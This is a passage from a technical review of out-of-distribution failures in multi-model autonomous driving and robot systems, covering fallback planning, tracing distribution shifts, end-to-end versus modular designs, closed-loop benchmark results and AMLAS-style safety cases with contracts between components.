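Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, avoid the wait by having their system, FORTRESS, do the slow reasoning in advance. During normal flight, one model marks possible landing places in the camera image, which takes about 5.8 seconds. Another lists ways in which the surroundings could be dangerous, such as high temperature or a nearby person, which takes between 4 and 16 seconds depending on the model. After an alarm, FORTRESS only has to compare the descriptions of nearby objects with this list (0.01 seconds) and plan a path (1.28 seconds). It also chooses its own landing places, whereas AESOP needs engineers to specify them.

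FORTRESS compares descriptions by their embeddings and counts a description as unsafe if it is closer to one of the listed dangers than nearly all of the stored safe descriptions are. For example, it can treat a ladder as safe and a person on a ladder as unsafe, even if its stored data contains no accidents. Ganai and colleagues tested the method on a four-legged robot in a room under construction and compared it with asking a language model about each scene directly.

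| Method | Unsafe scenes recognised | Safe scenes recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 82% | 98% | 90% |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 59% | 87% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 51% | 82% | 66% |
| Asking o3-mini | 95% | 80% | 87% |
| Asking o4-mini | 100% | 70% | 85% |

FORTRESS had the highest average, but only with Qwen2 embeddings, which were the worst of the three on a synthetic set of boat scenes. Engineers would have to know which embedding model to choose before the system enters the new environment. The average also gives equal weight to overlooking a danger and avoiding a safe place. If overlooking a danger is much worse, o4-mini's result is better, although its answer may come too late.

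In simulation, FORTRESS found safe landing paths more often than a planner based on AESOP, and it also worked on a real drone. A car would be harder to protect this way, because at 20 metres per second it travels about 26 metres during the 1.28 seconds of planning. FORTRESS also treats dangerous areas as fixed circles and does not yet handle moving goals, such as a gap in the next lane. It plans a fallback only after a separate monitor raises an alarm, so it can't help with a sweeper that none of the monitors detects.

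### Tracing a shift to its source

The car has seconds to respond, but engineers can take longer to find the cause. If tracks jump more often across many cars this week than last, the cause may be a new detector, a fault in the camera clocks or longer nights. An alarm on the predictor's input would look much the same in each case.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping the system's causes and effects. The map includes the data passed between components, settings such as the model version, and outside causes such as the weather. Engineers then use the map to answer three questions.

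- Which subsystem is responsible for the shift, and which team should deal with it?
- Which component within that subsystem could have introduced it?
- If nothing inside the system caused it, could a natural change outside explain it?

Engineers compare a reference period with the current one and estimate how much each mechanism on the map contributed to the shift. A mechanism is the rule by which one variable depends on its direct causes, such as how the tracks depend on the images. Leest and colleagues suggest making this estimate with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among several contributors.

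In the earlier example, the share of daylight scenes falls from 90% to 40%, and the old detector produces flawed tracks in 5% of day scenes and 15% of night scenes. If the manufacturer also installs a new detector that produces flawed tracks in 10% of day scenes and 40% of night scenes, engineers can calculate the share of scenes with flawed tracks for each combination of old or new detector and old or new scene mix.

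| Mix of scenes | Detector | Flawed tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 6% |
| New | Old | 11% |
| Old | New | 13% |
| New | New | 28% |

Flawed tracks have risen by 22 percentage points. Changing the scenes adds 5 points with the old detector and 15 with the new one, so the Shapley value of the scenes is the average, 10 points. Changing the detector adds 7 points with the old scenes and 17 with the new ones, so its Shapley value is 12 points. The two values add up to the full 22 points, including the part that arises only because the new detector is especially bad at night.

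With more than two mechanisms, the Shapley value averages over all possible orders of making the changes. Ten mechanisms give 1,024 combinations of old and new versions. Leest and colleagues estimate mechanisms statistically from recorded data, but a car's engineers could often get more reliable results by running the old and new detectors on the same recordings.

Leest and colleagues use the example of a marketing system that predicts which customers are likely to leave and then ranks promotional offers for them. A shift in the rankings might come from a failed data-processing job, a new policy on whom to contact, or a service outage that changed customers' behaviour. They propose the method without evaluating it, and call for controlled experiments and case studies. The method also assumes extensive records, and they acknowledge that tracing individual observations through a whole system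 is still an open problem. In a car, the map would also have to represent the closed loop, since the planner's output affects later images.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment on a model that predicts which users will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less or because a software fault replaces some of their activity counts with zeros. Only the first makes users more likely to leave, so finding the right source of the drop matters.

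Before the outcomes are known, engineers can estimate the model's current accuracy by assuming that either the users or the recording process has changed. The table gives each estimate's average error in F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

| What really changed | Assume no change in accuracy | Assume the users changed | Assume the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
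| Recording, through a software fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Assuming the wrong source gave worse estimates than assuming the model's accuracy had not changed. When both sources changed, assuming either one alone was also worse than assuming unchanged accuracy. In further tests on real data sets with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved the estimates. The experiment does not test the causal maps, and none of its data came from a robot. But a car's engineers face the same choice when tracks change, because they may need more training images if nights have grown longer, but need to repair the camera's clock if it is faulty.

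## Would a single end-to-end model remove the problem?

Many of the difficulties described so far arise where one model's output becomes another's input. Building the car around a single network that maps sensor data to a path or action removes some of these mismatches, but out-of-distribution data remains a problem because the network still has a training distribution and its later layers still depend on what the earlier layers compute.

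### The designs in use in 2026

Developers use several designs, ranging from separate models to a single network.

| Design | What passes between the parts | How engineers train it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, trained separately | Boxes, tracks and predicted paths | Each model on its own labelled data | The four-model car |
| Modular, trained jointly | Learned features, often alongside boxes and maps | Errors in the final plan also adjust the earlier parts | Waymo's current system |
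| End-to-end driving model | Features inside one network | The whole network, from sensor data to path or action | Tesla's FSD (Supervised) |
| Vision-language-action model | Features from pretrained image and language networks | On web data, then on robot demonstrations | OpenVLA, a robot-control model |

The categories of end-to-end and modular systems overlap. Researchers usually call UniAD end-to-end, although it has recognisable parts for detection and forecasting. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) lists Waymo among the developers of end-to-end systems, but Waymo contrasts its own design with such systems.

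Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a jointly trained system. One encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects, road features and embeddings. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, adds information about rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A decoder uses both outputs to forecast other road users' movements, draw a map and propose paths for the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company has moved from many specialised models to fewer, larger ones, but keeps a separate safety layer in the car. This layer, which also uses AI, checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

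In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, describes a single network that takes in camera video and other sensor data and outputs the car's next steering and acceleration commands. In the talk, he mentions no separate layer that checks these commands. In FSD (Supervised), however, a human driver has to watch the road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, describes a system that monitors the driver with a cabin camera and a torque sensor, and slows the car to a stop if the driver ignores its warnings. Tesla also counts emergency-braking events while FSD is driving, so emergency braking evidently stays active. It may not be an independent check, because according to a profile published with the talk, the end-to-end system enables emergency braking for crossing vehicles. The profile also reports that Elluswamy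 said in early 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin run without a safety driver.

Wayve, a British company, also develops end-to-end driving software. Its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan reports commercial robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026. S&P Global's *Nissan unveils ProPILOT featuring AI in Ariya prototypes for urban navigation* describes a prototype that combines Wayve's camera-based software with Nissan's own lidar-based perception. GreenFleet's *Nissan to introduce AI driver assistance tech from Wayve* reports that the first production car is due in Japan in fiscal year 2027. If the two systems disagree about an obstacle, the car needs a way to resolve the conflict, so the combined design still has an interface to test.

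Vision-language-action (VLA) models apply a similar idea to general-purpose robots. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the usual three parts. A visual encoder turns camera images into embeddings, a language model combines these with an instruction such as "put the red block in the bowl", and an action decoder outputs the robot's movements. Most VLA models learn by copying demonstrations. Let o≤ₜ be everything the robot has observed up to time t, l the instruction and aₜ the demonstrated action. Training minimises

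L(θ) = −E[Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l)],

where π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to the action and E is the average over demonstrations. The formula includes only situations that the demonstrations contain, so it doesn't constrain what the robot does elsewhere, and its mistakes can compound like those of the imitation-trained planner. Some VLA models output a whole block of future actions from one observation, which makes the movement smoother but means that the robot acts for longer on each image.

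### What end-to-end training removes

In the four-model car, engineers decided that a track would contain a position, heading, speed and class. Elluswamy calls the interface between perception and planning "ill-defined" and argues that it can lose critical information, including the uncertainty that later stages need. In one of his examples, a car on a two-way road drives around a large puddle through the empty oncoming lane. To program this, engineers would have to assign a penalty to driving through water and weigh it against the risk of using the other lane. In another example, the car waits for chickens that are crossing the road but reverses and drives around geese that are standing still. Tesla selected these clips, so they show what the network can do but not how often it fails.

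An end-to-end model could help in a case like the street sweeper. In the modular car, the detector passes on only a box labelled "car", so the predictor gets no information about the sweeper's brushes or warning light. In an end-to-end network, the features that represent the brushes and light can reach the layers that plan the path.

Joint training also removes the mismatch between hand-corrected tracks and real ones, because the later layers learn from the features that the earlier layers compute, including their flaws. This meets the data-processing inequality's condition on training data.

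However, a large shift in the images can still change the inputs to the later layers. Those layers may also receive cleaner inputs in training than in use, as can happen with a retrained predictor.

An end-to-end network may also lose the information that an interface would discard. Training preserves the differences between images that helped the network drive in the training scenes. If none of those scenes contained a sweeper, training did not require the network to distinguish one from a car.

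Engineers can also reduce the loss of information while keeping separate modules, by attaching uncertainty estimates to tracks, as described earlier, or by passing embeddings alongside the boxes. Waymo passes embeddings and keeps explicit objects and road features for checking the planned path.

### What engineers lose

An end-to-end network may have no boxes or tracks for an engineer to correct when tracing the cause of a bad path. Writing requirements for its parts is also hard. A manufacturer can require a detector to find a stated share of pedestrians within 50 metres, but there is no equivalent requirement for the numbers in a network's twentieth layer.

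Sifakis and Harel argue that no rigorous validation techniques exist for end-to-end systems. They favour a hybrid design, with learned perception and conventional decision-making. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety requirements. Waymo published no test results with this claim, and Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo promotes favour Waymo, which has a head start. Tesla has an equally strong commercial interest in the opposite conclusion.

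Elluswamy replies that an end-to-end network can have outputs besides driving commands. Engineers can prompt Tesla's network to output the space that objects occupy, the positions of traffic lights and road edges, or an explanation in words. He argues that these outputs help engineers debug the network and give some assurance of safety.

Their value as a check depends on whether the driving commands agree with them. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested driving models in the CARLA simulator and found disagreements in both directions.

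| Model and scene | Additional output | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, road blocked by vehicles | Correct box around a vehicle | Full speed, collision |
| TransFuser++, badly parked vehicle | Box with the wrong orientation | Sometimes avoids the vehicle |
| SimLingo, pedestrians walking in the lane | Often a car or cyclist that isn't there | Slows down, but eventually hits a pedestrian |

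A monitor that checked only the boxes would have missed the collision in the first scene and raised a needless alarm in the second. These are research models. Tesla's network may be more consistent, but its developers would have to show that.

Supporters of end-to-end training can also answer that tests of separate components are weaker evidence than they appear. In the stereo-camera experiment described earlier, a network improved on its own test while most of the detectors that used its output got worse. Manufacturers have to test the complete car, whatever its design.

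The evidence for FSD (Supervised) is mostly of this kind. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and checked how Tesla had collected its data. Tesla reports more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with no safety-critical events. In roundabouts, the car passed 98.9% of 6,974 tests, so it failed about 77. The pass rate doesn't show whether the car failed because it missed another vehicle, misjudged a gap or chose a poor path, although engineers may be able to find out from the recordings.

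Tesla's fleet-wide figures also do not separate driving by weather, lighting or traffic density, which are common sources of distribution shift. The fixed-route tests record weather and time of day, but they cover far fewer places.

A further objection is that one unfamiliar input can affect every function of the network at once. In one *Fail2Drive* scenario, a wall blocks the road, and four out of five walls carry a full-size picture of a road. Gerstenecker and colleagues scored models from 0 to 100 by combining a driving score with the share of routes completed successfully. The four best models all fell from about 100 to 0. With one of the pictures, SimLingo planned a path along the painted road and identified a vehicle in the picture as if it were real, so the picture caused errors in both its path and its description.

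Lidar data did not prevent TransFuser++ from hitting the wall, although lidar measures depth and the picture on the wall had none. A separate rule that stopped the car for any large surface across its lane would probably have prevented the collision. Tesla and Waymo could each add such a rule to their designs. Designers can therefore use separate checks and still let an end-to-end network propose the path.

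### Several heads on one backbone

In many current systems, a large network called the backbone turns sensor data into features, and several smaller networks called heads use those features for particular tasks. One head might draw boxes around objects while another plans a path. Engineers often pretrain the backbone on a large general data set and then train the heads on driving or robot data.

Sharing a backbone saves computing power and gives every head the benefit of the backbone's large training set, but it also means the heads can fail together. Let b be the backbone, x an image with a sweeper, and x′ a similar image with a car. If b(x) = b(x′), then h(b(x)) = h(b(x′)) for every head h, so no head can tell the two images apart from these features, however well it is trained.

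An example with invented numbers shows the effect on safety. Suppose a box head and a free-space head, which marks where the car can drive, each miss 2% of unusual obstacles. If they failed independently, both would miss the same obstacle in 0.04% of cases. If instead the shared backbone loses the obstacle in 1.5% of cases, and each head independently misses about 0.5% of the rest, both miss the same obstacle in about 1.5% of cases, nearly 40 times as many. Testing each head separately would not reveal the difference, because each still misses about 2%.

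TransFuser++, which uses shared features for perception and planning, had failures of this kind in *Fail2Drive*. In one scene, its lidar data clearly showed an unfamiliar obstacle, but it drew no box around the obstacle and didn't avoid it. On the blocked road, it drew the right box but drove on, so the heads can also fail separately. The published scenes don't show how often each kind of failure happens, so they can't be used to estimate the correlation between the heads' failures.

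The same concern applies to a safety layer. If Waymo's validation layer relied only on the explicit objects from the main model, it could approve a path through a pedestrian the model had missed. The layer also needs information from another source to be independent of the main model.

Sharing a model can also weaken testing. Waymo adapts one foundation model to drive, simulate traffic and evaluate drives. It warns that without a good evaluator, which it calls the Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But the Critic is built from the same foundation model, so a single gap in that model could lead the driving model to mishandle a situation, the simulator to omit it and the Critic to overlook it. The three models may not share every gap, because they receive different further training and Waymo also uses real driving data and human judgement.

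An input can also be out of distribution for a head even when the image is familiar to the backbone. Suppose a household robot's visual encoder learned from web images that include thousands of glass jugs, but its action decoder learned only from demonstrations with plastic cups. The encoder produces suitable features for a glass jug, and the language model may name it correctly. But the action decoder never received such features during training, so it may grip the jug too hard.

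A head's training distribution is the distribution of b(x) over the images used to train it, and this can be much narrower than the backbone's training distribution. Li and colleagues report that developers usually freeze the visual encoder of a VLA model or change it only slightly, to preserve what it learned from web data. Developers then train the model on robot demonstrations. A leading collection, Open X-Embodiment, combines about one million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions. This is large for robotics, but no home has exactly the same objects and layout as those institutions.

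SimLingo's results are consistent with such a gap. It builds on a vision-language model that had almost certainly processed many images of pedestrians, yet SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7 when pedestrians walked along its lane, and it collided in 87% of cases. SimLingo also described cars and cyclists that weren't there, which Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the language in its driving data.

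Freezing the backbone at least keeps the heads' inputs stable. If engineers update the backbone, the features change for every head at once, and the entanglement described earlier occurs inside a single network.

### Closed-loop tests under shifted conditions

End-to-end models need closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, engineers only compare the model's planned path with a recorded human path. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that designs optimised for open-loop tests often fail to generalise to closed-loop driving. Elluswamy also warns that excellent open-loop results may not lead to good driving.

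*Fail2Drive* provides the most useful closed-loop results for this question. It consists of 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, with an average length of 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one includes a change not found in standard CARLA scenarios, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a construction site without its usual cones. The table gives the average success rate over three runs and the fall as a percentage of the rate on the unchanged routes.

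| System | Main input | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a vision-language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
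| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D | Hand-written rules and true simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The success rates of the seven learned models fell by 22.8% on average. Orion's fell the least, but it completed barely half of the ordinary routes, so its rate had less room to fall. SimLingo's large fall suggests that pretraining on web images and text does not by itself make a driving model robust.

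PlanT 2.0 is the closest of these to a planner in a modular car, because it receives a list of objects instead of images. The simulator supplied this list without errors, yet PlanT 2.0 had the largest fall in score. When the researchers removed the cones from a construction site and left the large warning sign, its combined score fell from 100 to 0. A learned planner can therefore fail on an unfamiliar arrangement of objects even with perfect perception, and replacing the modules with one network does not prevent this.

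The size of the drop depended heavily on the type of change. For the four best models, the combined score fell by 7.2% on average when the car only had to slow down or stop for something that looked different, by about 34% when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 53.6% when it needed unusual behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. Training images of more kinds of obstacle might help with the steering, but handling the blocked road also requires training examples in which waiting is the right action.

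The rule-based system did far better, but it received the true state of the simulation, and the researchers had extended its rules to handle these scenarios. Its results show that the routes are solvable, but they are not evidence for modular cars in general.

There is still no fair closed-loop comparison of modular and end-to-end driving under shifted conditions. *Fail2Drive* contains no complete modular system in which a learned detector, tracker, predictor and planner work from raw sensor data. Its models also differ in their sensors and training data, so even the differences in results between the end-to-end models can't be attributed to their design. *DriveE2E* (2025), another closed-loop benchmark, tests five end-to-end models and no modular system. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* compares types of network and training data, but only within end-to-end driving. *End-to-End Learning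 vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), a narrative review, lists standardised benchmarks across the designs as future work. The forecasting experiment by Xu and colleagues did compare the two approaches on the same recorded drives, with mixed results, but it was open-loop and tested systems from 2023.

Crash figures from public roads don't show whether a single end-to-end model is safer than a system of several models. Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD (Supervised) than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. A human supervised those miles, so the figures measure the network and the driver together. Waymo, whose cars drive with nobody at the wheel, reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. The companies use different sensors, roads, crash definitions and comparison groups,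 so the difference between their figures can't be attributed to how they divide the driving task among networks.

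## What must a safety case show about each model during its life?

A manufacturer has to argue that the finished car is safe enough, however many models the car runs. If it runs several, the argument needs evidence about each model and about the data that pass between them. Both the models and the data can change after the car goes on sale.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers one learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is a later account that uses a stop-sign detector as its worked example. For each of six stages, AMLAS provides an argument pattern,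 which is a set of linked claims with blanks. Engineers fill in the blanks for their own component and attach the evidence. The top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements assigned to it in a defined environment.

AMLAS focuses on perception and prediction models that learn from labelled examples, so it suits the motion predictor in the four-model car. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error, as a planner might. The table applies AMLAS's six stages to the predictor.

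| Stage | Question about the predictor's data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | In which situations can a wrong forecast cause harm? | Hazard analysis of the whole car; description of the predictor's interfaces |
| Safety requirements | How good must forecasts be, and for what range of tracks? | Expert review; simulation of a car whose predictor only just meets the requirements |
| Data | Do the training tracks cover those the predictor will receive? | Analysis of coverage; log of how engineers produced the data |
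| Learning | Does the model meet the requirements on tracks held back from training? | Internal test results; log of design decisions |
| Verification | Does it meet them on difficult tracks chosen by an independent team? | Verification results |
| Deployment | Are the tracks in the finished car the ones the engineers assumed, and do they stay so? | Integration tests; monitors; log of assumptions |

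### From a hazard to a requirement

AMLAS starts with the hazards of the whole car. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues begin with the number of signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, which engineers could base on how many a careful human driver misses. Dividing this number by the number of signs along those miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera takes many images of each sign, so the requirement for a single image also depends on how the decision software combines detections. In the example, the detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it.

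It matters whether the 95% in such a requirement applies to each sign or is an average over all images. At 20 metres per second and ten images a second, the car takes 40 images over those 80 metres. If the 95% applies to each sign, the detector may miss a sign in two of its 40 images. If it is an average, a detector could find 19 signs out of 20 in every image that shows them and never find the twentieth. Both detectors would get the same score on a shuffled collection of images, but only the second would cause the car to drive through a junction without stopping.

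A requirement for the predictor might be that, for cyclists within 40 metres of the car's planned path, its 95% region contains the cyclist's position three seconds later in at least 95% of cases. The requirement also needs to limit the size of that region, since the predictor could otherwise meet it with regions too large for the planner to use.

Engineers then translate the requirement into a measurement of the model. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes, so a detector could reach 0.90 with accurate boxes while missing too many signs. Paterson and colleagues accept that engineers must still show that a detector with this score meets each of the original requirements.

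The model also has to maintain its score as conditions vary. The list of conditions has four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations, although some will not occur in practice.

The predictor needs a different list because rain affects its inputs only indirectly, as noisier positions, gaps and changes of class. Its engineers can't complete this stage without measuring what the detector and tracker produce in heavy rain, because they need that data to set the ranges.

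AMLAS suggests simulation as one way to check the requirements themselves. Engineers could give the planner forecasts with errors exactly as large as the requirements allow and see whether the car still avoids collisions. If it doesn't, the requirements are too weak, no matter how well the finished predictor performs.

### Four criteria for the training data

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) proposes that data for a safety-related model should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. AMLAS uses the same four criteria.

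Relevant data reflect the behaviour engineers want in the intended operating conditions. Images of German road signs, for instance, are not relevant to a car for British roads. For the predictor, relevance also depends on the detector and tracker that produced the tracks. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues accept images from a different camera because it has comparable performance and the same resolution. Comparable average error would not be enough to justify using data from a different tracker, since one tracker may leave gaps where another makes positions jump.

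Data leakage can also make data irrelevant. Ashmore and colleagues use this term for training data that contain information the model won't have in use. Hand-corrected tracks are at risk because annotators can watch the whole recording. If they smooth a cyclist's past positions after seeing him turn, those positions may contain a hint of the turn, and the predictor can learn to rely on it even though the car's own tracker never provides it.

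Completeness concerns how the examples cover the possible inputs. Ashmore and colleagues divide these inputs into overlapping sets.

- The input domain is everything the software can accept, which for the predictor includes a pedestrian moving at 90 metres per second.
- The operational domain is what the model may receive in its intended conditions.
- The failure domain is what it may receive if something else in the system has failed.
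- The adversarial domain is what it may receive from an attacker.

Ashmore and colleagues classify a fly on the camera lens as part of the operational domain and a cracked lens as part of the failure domain. The boundary is less clear when a model's input comes from other learned models. A tracker that swaps two people's identities in a crowd has made an error, but nothing has broken, and it will do the same on any busy street. Such errors belong in the operational domain of the predictor that uses the tracker's output, and the predictor's training data should include them. A fault in the camera's clock belongs in the failure domain. To cover that domain, engineers examine the system's design for failures that could alter the model's input. They usually have to create the examples artificially, and Ashmore and colleagues list how to do this verifiably as an open problem.

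One of their methods for finding gaps suits tracks better than images. Engineers look for large empty boxes in the input space, which are combinations of ranges that contain no training example. In an image with millions of pixel values, nearly every box is empty. A track has far fewer quantities, and people can name them. An empty box labelled "pedestrian, one to two metres per second, motorway lane" describes a situation that an engineer can understand and a car can detect while driving.

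Balance concerns how many examples of each kind the data set contains. Paterson and colleagues require equal numbers of every road sign for the stop-sign detector, but balancing the predictor's data needs more care. Suppose 5% of cyclists at a junction turn and 95% ride straight on, and a certain track is twice as common among those who turn. The correct probability of a turn for that track is 0.05 × 2 / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95), or about 10%. If engineers balance the data so that half the cyclists turn, a well-trained predictor learns 0.5 × 2 / (0.5 × 2 + 0.5), or 67%. The engineers have created a label shift, and the car will brake for cyclists who nearly all ride straight on. Balancing can still help the model learn what a turn looks like, but engineers then have to correct its probabilities to reflect the real frequencies.

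Accuracy covers sensor errors and labelling errors. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The detector's annotators might choose one answer and the predictor's annotators the other. Each data set would be consistent, so checking either one alone would find no error, but "cyclist" would mean one thing in the detector's output and another in the predictor's training data.

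### Testing the model and installing it in the car

Training is partly random, so engineers usually produce many candidate models, several of which may meet the requirements. Paterson and colleagues choose among stop-sign detectors by weighing missed signs against false detections. For the predictor, the right trade-off depends on the planner. A planner that eases off the accelerator for a possible turn can tolerate more false warnings than one that brakes hard.

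An independent team then tests the chosen model on verification data that its developers have not used. These data should over-represent difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. To estimate the error rate on the road, engineers therefore have to weight the error rate for each kind of case by how often that kind occurs there.

The predictor's test drives should also be new to the detector and the tracker. Otherwise the predictor gets cleaner tracks in testing than it will in use. This is the same problem described earlier for its training data.

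For some properties, engineers can add a mathematical proof. Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that can verify that fog below a certain level will not change a network's answer for any image in the verification set. In their illustration, the detector's score stays above 0.90 until the fog reaches 0.5 on the tool's scale, and engineers then argue that fog in normal operation stays below that level. A similar proof for the predictor might show that moving every past position by up to ten centimetres shifts the forecast by less than a metre. The proof would cover only the tested tracks, and it wouldn't apply to a swapped identity, which can move a position by several metres. Paterson and colleagues add that these methods do not yet scale to the networks in many industrial systems.

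The deployment stage begins with a log of everything the safety argument assumes about the finished car, including its sensors, computer and software libraries. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter library than the one used in development, and converting the network to that library makes its stored weights less precise. The engineers therefore repeat the verification tests on the car's own hardware. In a car with several models, compressing the detector also changes the tracks that the predictor receives, so the predictor needs new integration tests even though it has not itself changed.

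### A contract between the tracker and the predictor

The predictor's log will include many assumptions about tracks, and somebody has to check that the tracker's output satisfies them. Engineers can write the predictor's assumptions and the tracker's guarantees as assume-guarantee contracts. Under a contract (A, G), a component whose inputs satisfy the assumption A produces outputs that satisfy the guarantee G. Two components are compatible if the upstream component's guarantee implies the downstream component's assumption. Paterson and colleagues cite earlier work by Burton and others that applies such contracts to learned components, with the aim of verifying a system module by module.

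The table shows part of an invented contract.

| Property of the tracks | The predictor assumes | The tracker guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Age on arrival | Below 100 milliseconds | Below 80 milliseconds |
| Position error | Below 0.5 m in 95% of positions | Below 0.4 m in 95% of positions, up to 60 m away |
| Hidden objects | A flag on every estimated position | A flag on every estimated position |
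| Swapped identities | At most 1 track in 100 | At most 1 track in 200 on ordinary streets, 1 in 40 in crowds |
| Meaning of "pedestrian" | Includes people pushing bicycles | Includes people pushing bicycles |

The contract shows two gaps before the car is driven. In crowds, the tracker swaps identities at two and a half times the rate assumed for the predictor. Beyond 60 metres, the tracker has no guaranteed position accuracy. The engineers could improve the tracker, retrain the predictor on tracks with more swaps, or have the planner keep the car slow near crowds and ignore distant forecasts.

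A learned model can rarely guarantee anything in every case, so most of these guarantees are percentages. They can still be combined:

P(bad forecast) ≤ P(A is broken) + P(bad forecast, given that A holds).

If the tracker breaks the contract on 3% of tracks and the predictor fails on 2% of the tracks that satisfy it, at most 5% of forecasts are bad. This limit holds whether or not the two kinds of failure are independent, but both percentages must describe the same mix of situations, so distribution shift can invalidate it. In the earlier day-and-night example, the share of clean tracks fell from 94% to 89% because the car drove more at night. A guarantee of 90% clean tracks would have failed even though the tracker hadn't changed. Separate guarantees of 95% by day and 85% at night would have held, so it is safer to guarantee a rate for each condition than an average across conditions.

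The car's software can check some of the clauses while the car is driving, such as the age of a track and the flag for estimated positions. Engineers need labelled recordings to check position errors and classes, so the software wouldn't notice that the street sweeper classified as "car" breaks the contract. Clauses about tracks can't cover a pedestrian whom the tracker never reports. A limit on missed objects belongs in the requirements for the detector and the tracker, and the planner depends on that limit.

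Even requirements written for a single model often contain an unstated contract with the rest of the system. The stop-sign example limits false signs to fewer than 1% of images. At ten images a second, that permits a false sign every ten seconds on average, which is tolerable only if the decision software waits for several detections. If it waits for three in a row and the errors are independent, the car will stop for a false sign about once in 28 hours of driving. But an advertising board that resembles a stop sign causes the same error in image after image, so waiting for three detections doesn't help.

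In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues require a pedestrian detector to draw boxes no more than 10% larger than the smallest box that fits. Suppose the tracker calculates distance from the box's height. A pedestrian 50 metres away in a box 10% too tall then appears to be about 45 metres away. If the excess varies between images, she also appears to move. The tracker's engineers would have to decide whether they can accept this error, and they may not know that the detector's requirement allows it.

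### An example record for one model

Engineers need to find these assumptions when something changes, perhaps years later and in another team. A record for each model can keep them in one place. The example entries below are invented.

| Entry | Motion predictor |
|---|---|
| Version | 4.2 |
| Input | Up to five seconds of track, ten positions a second, in metres; class; flag for estimated positions; road map in format 7 |
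| Output | Six paths over the next six seconds, with probabilities that add up to 1 |
| Training data | 1.8 million tracks from two cities; turns over-represented, probabilities corrected afterwards |
| Upstream versions in the training data | Detector 9.1, tracker 3.0 |
| Upstream versions approved for use | Detectors 9.1 and 9.2, as compressed for the car; tracker 3.0 |
| Dependents | Planner 6.0; the traffic model in the test simulator |
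| Known weaknesses | Pedestrians on motorways; dense crowds |
| OOD detector | Version 4.2-b; threshold set so that 1% of ordinary tracks exceed it |
| Events that reopen the safety argument | A new detector, tracker, map format or planner; a new software library or computer; alarms on more than 2% of tracks for a week; a wider ODD; a newly discovered hazard |

A simulator that moves its road users according to the predictor's forecasts depends on the predictor, which is easy to overlook. A new predictor then changes the planner's tests, and a planner may pass because the simulated traffic has become easier to predict. Replacing the planner is also on the list of events, although the planner is downstream of the predictor, because a new planner changes the tracks that the predictor receives.

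When engineers reopen the argument after a change, they use transfer assurance, described earlier, to keep the evidence that is still valid. The record shows which models to include in that analysis. A new tracker, for example, affects the predictor's contract and its OOD threshold, but not the evidence that annotators drew the detector's boxes correctly.

### Do safe components make a safe system?

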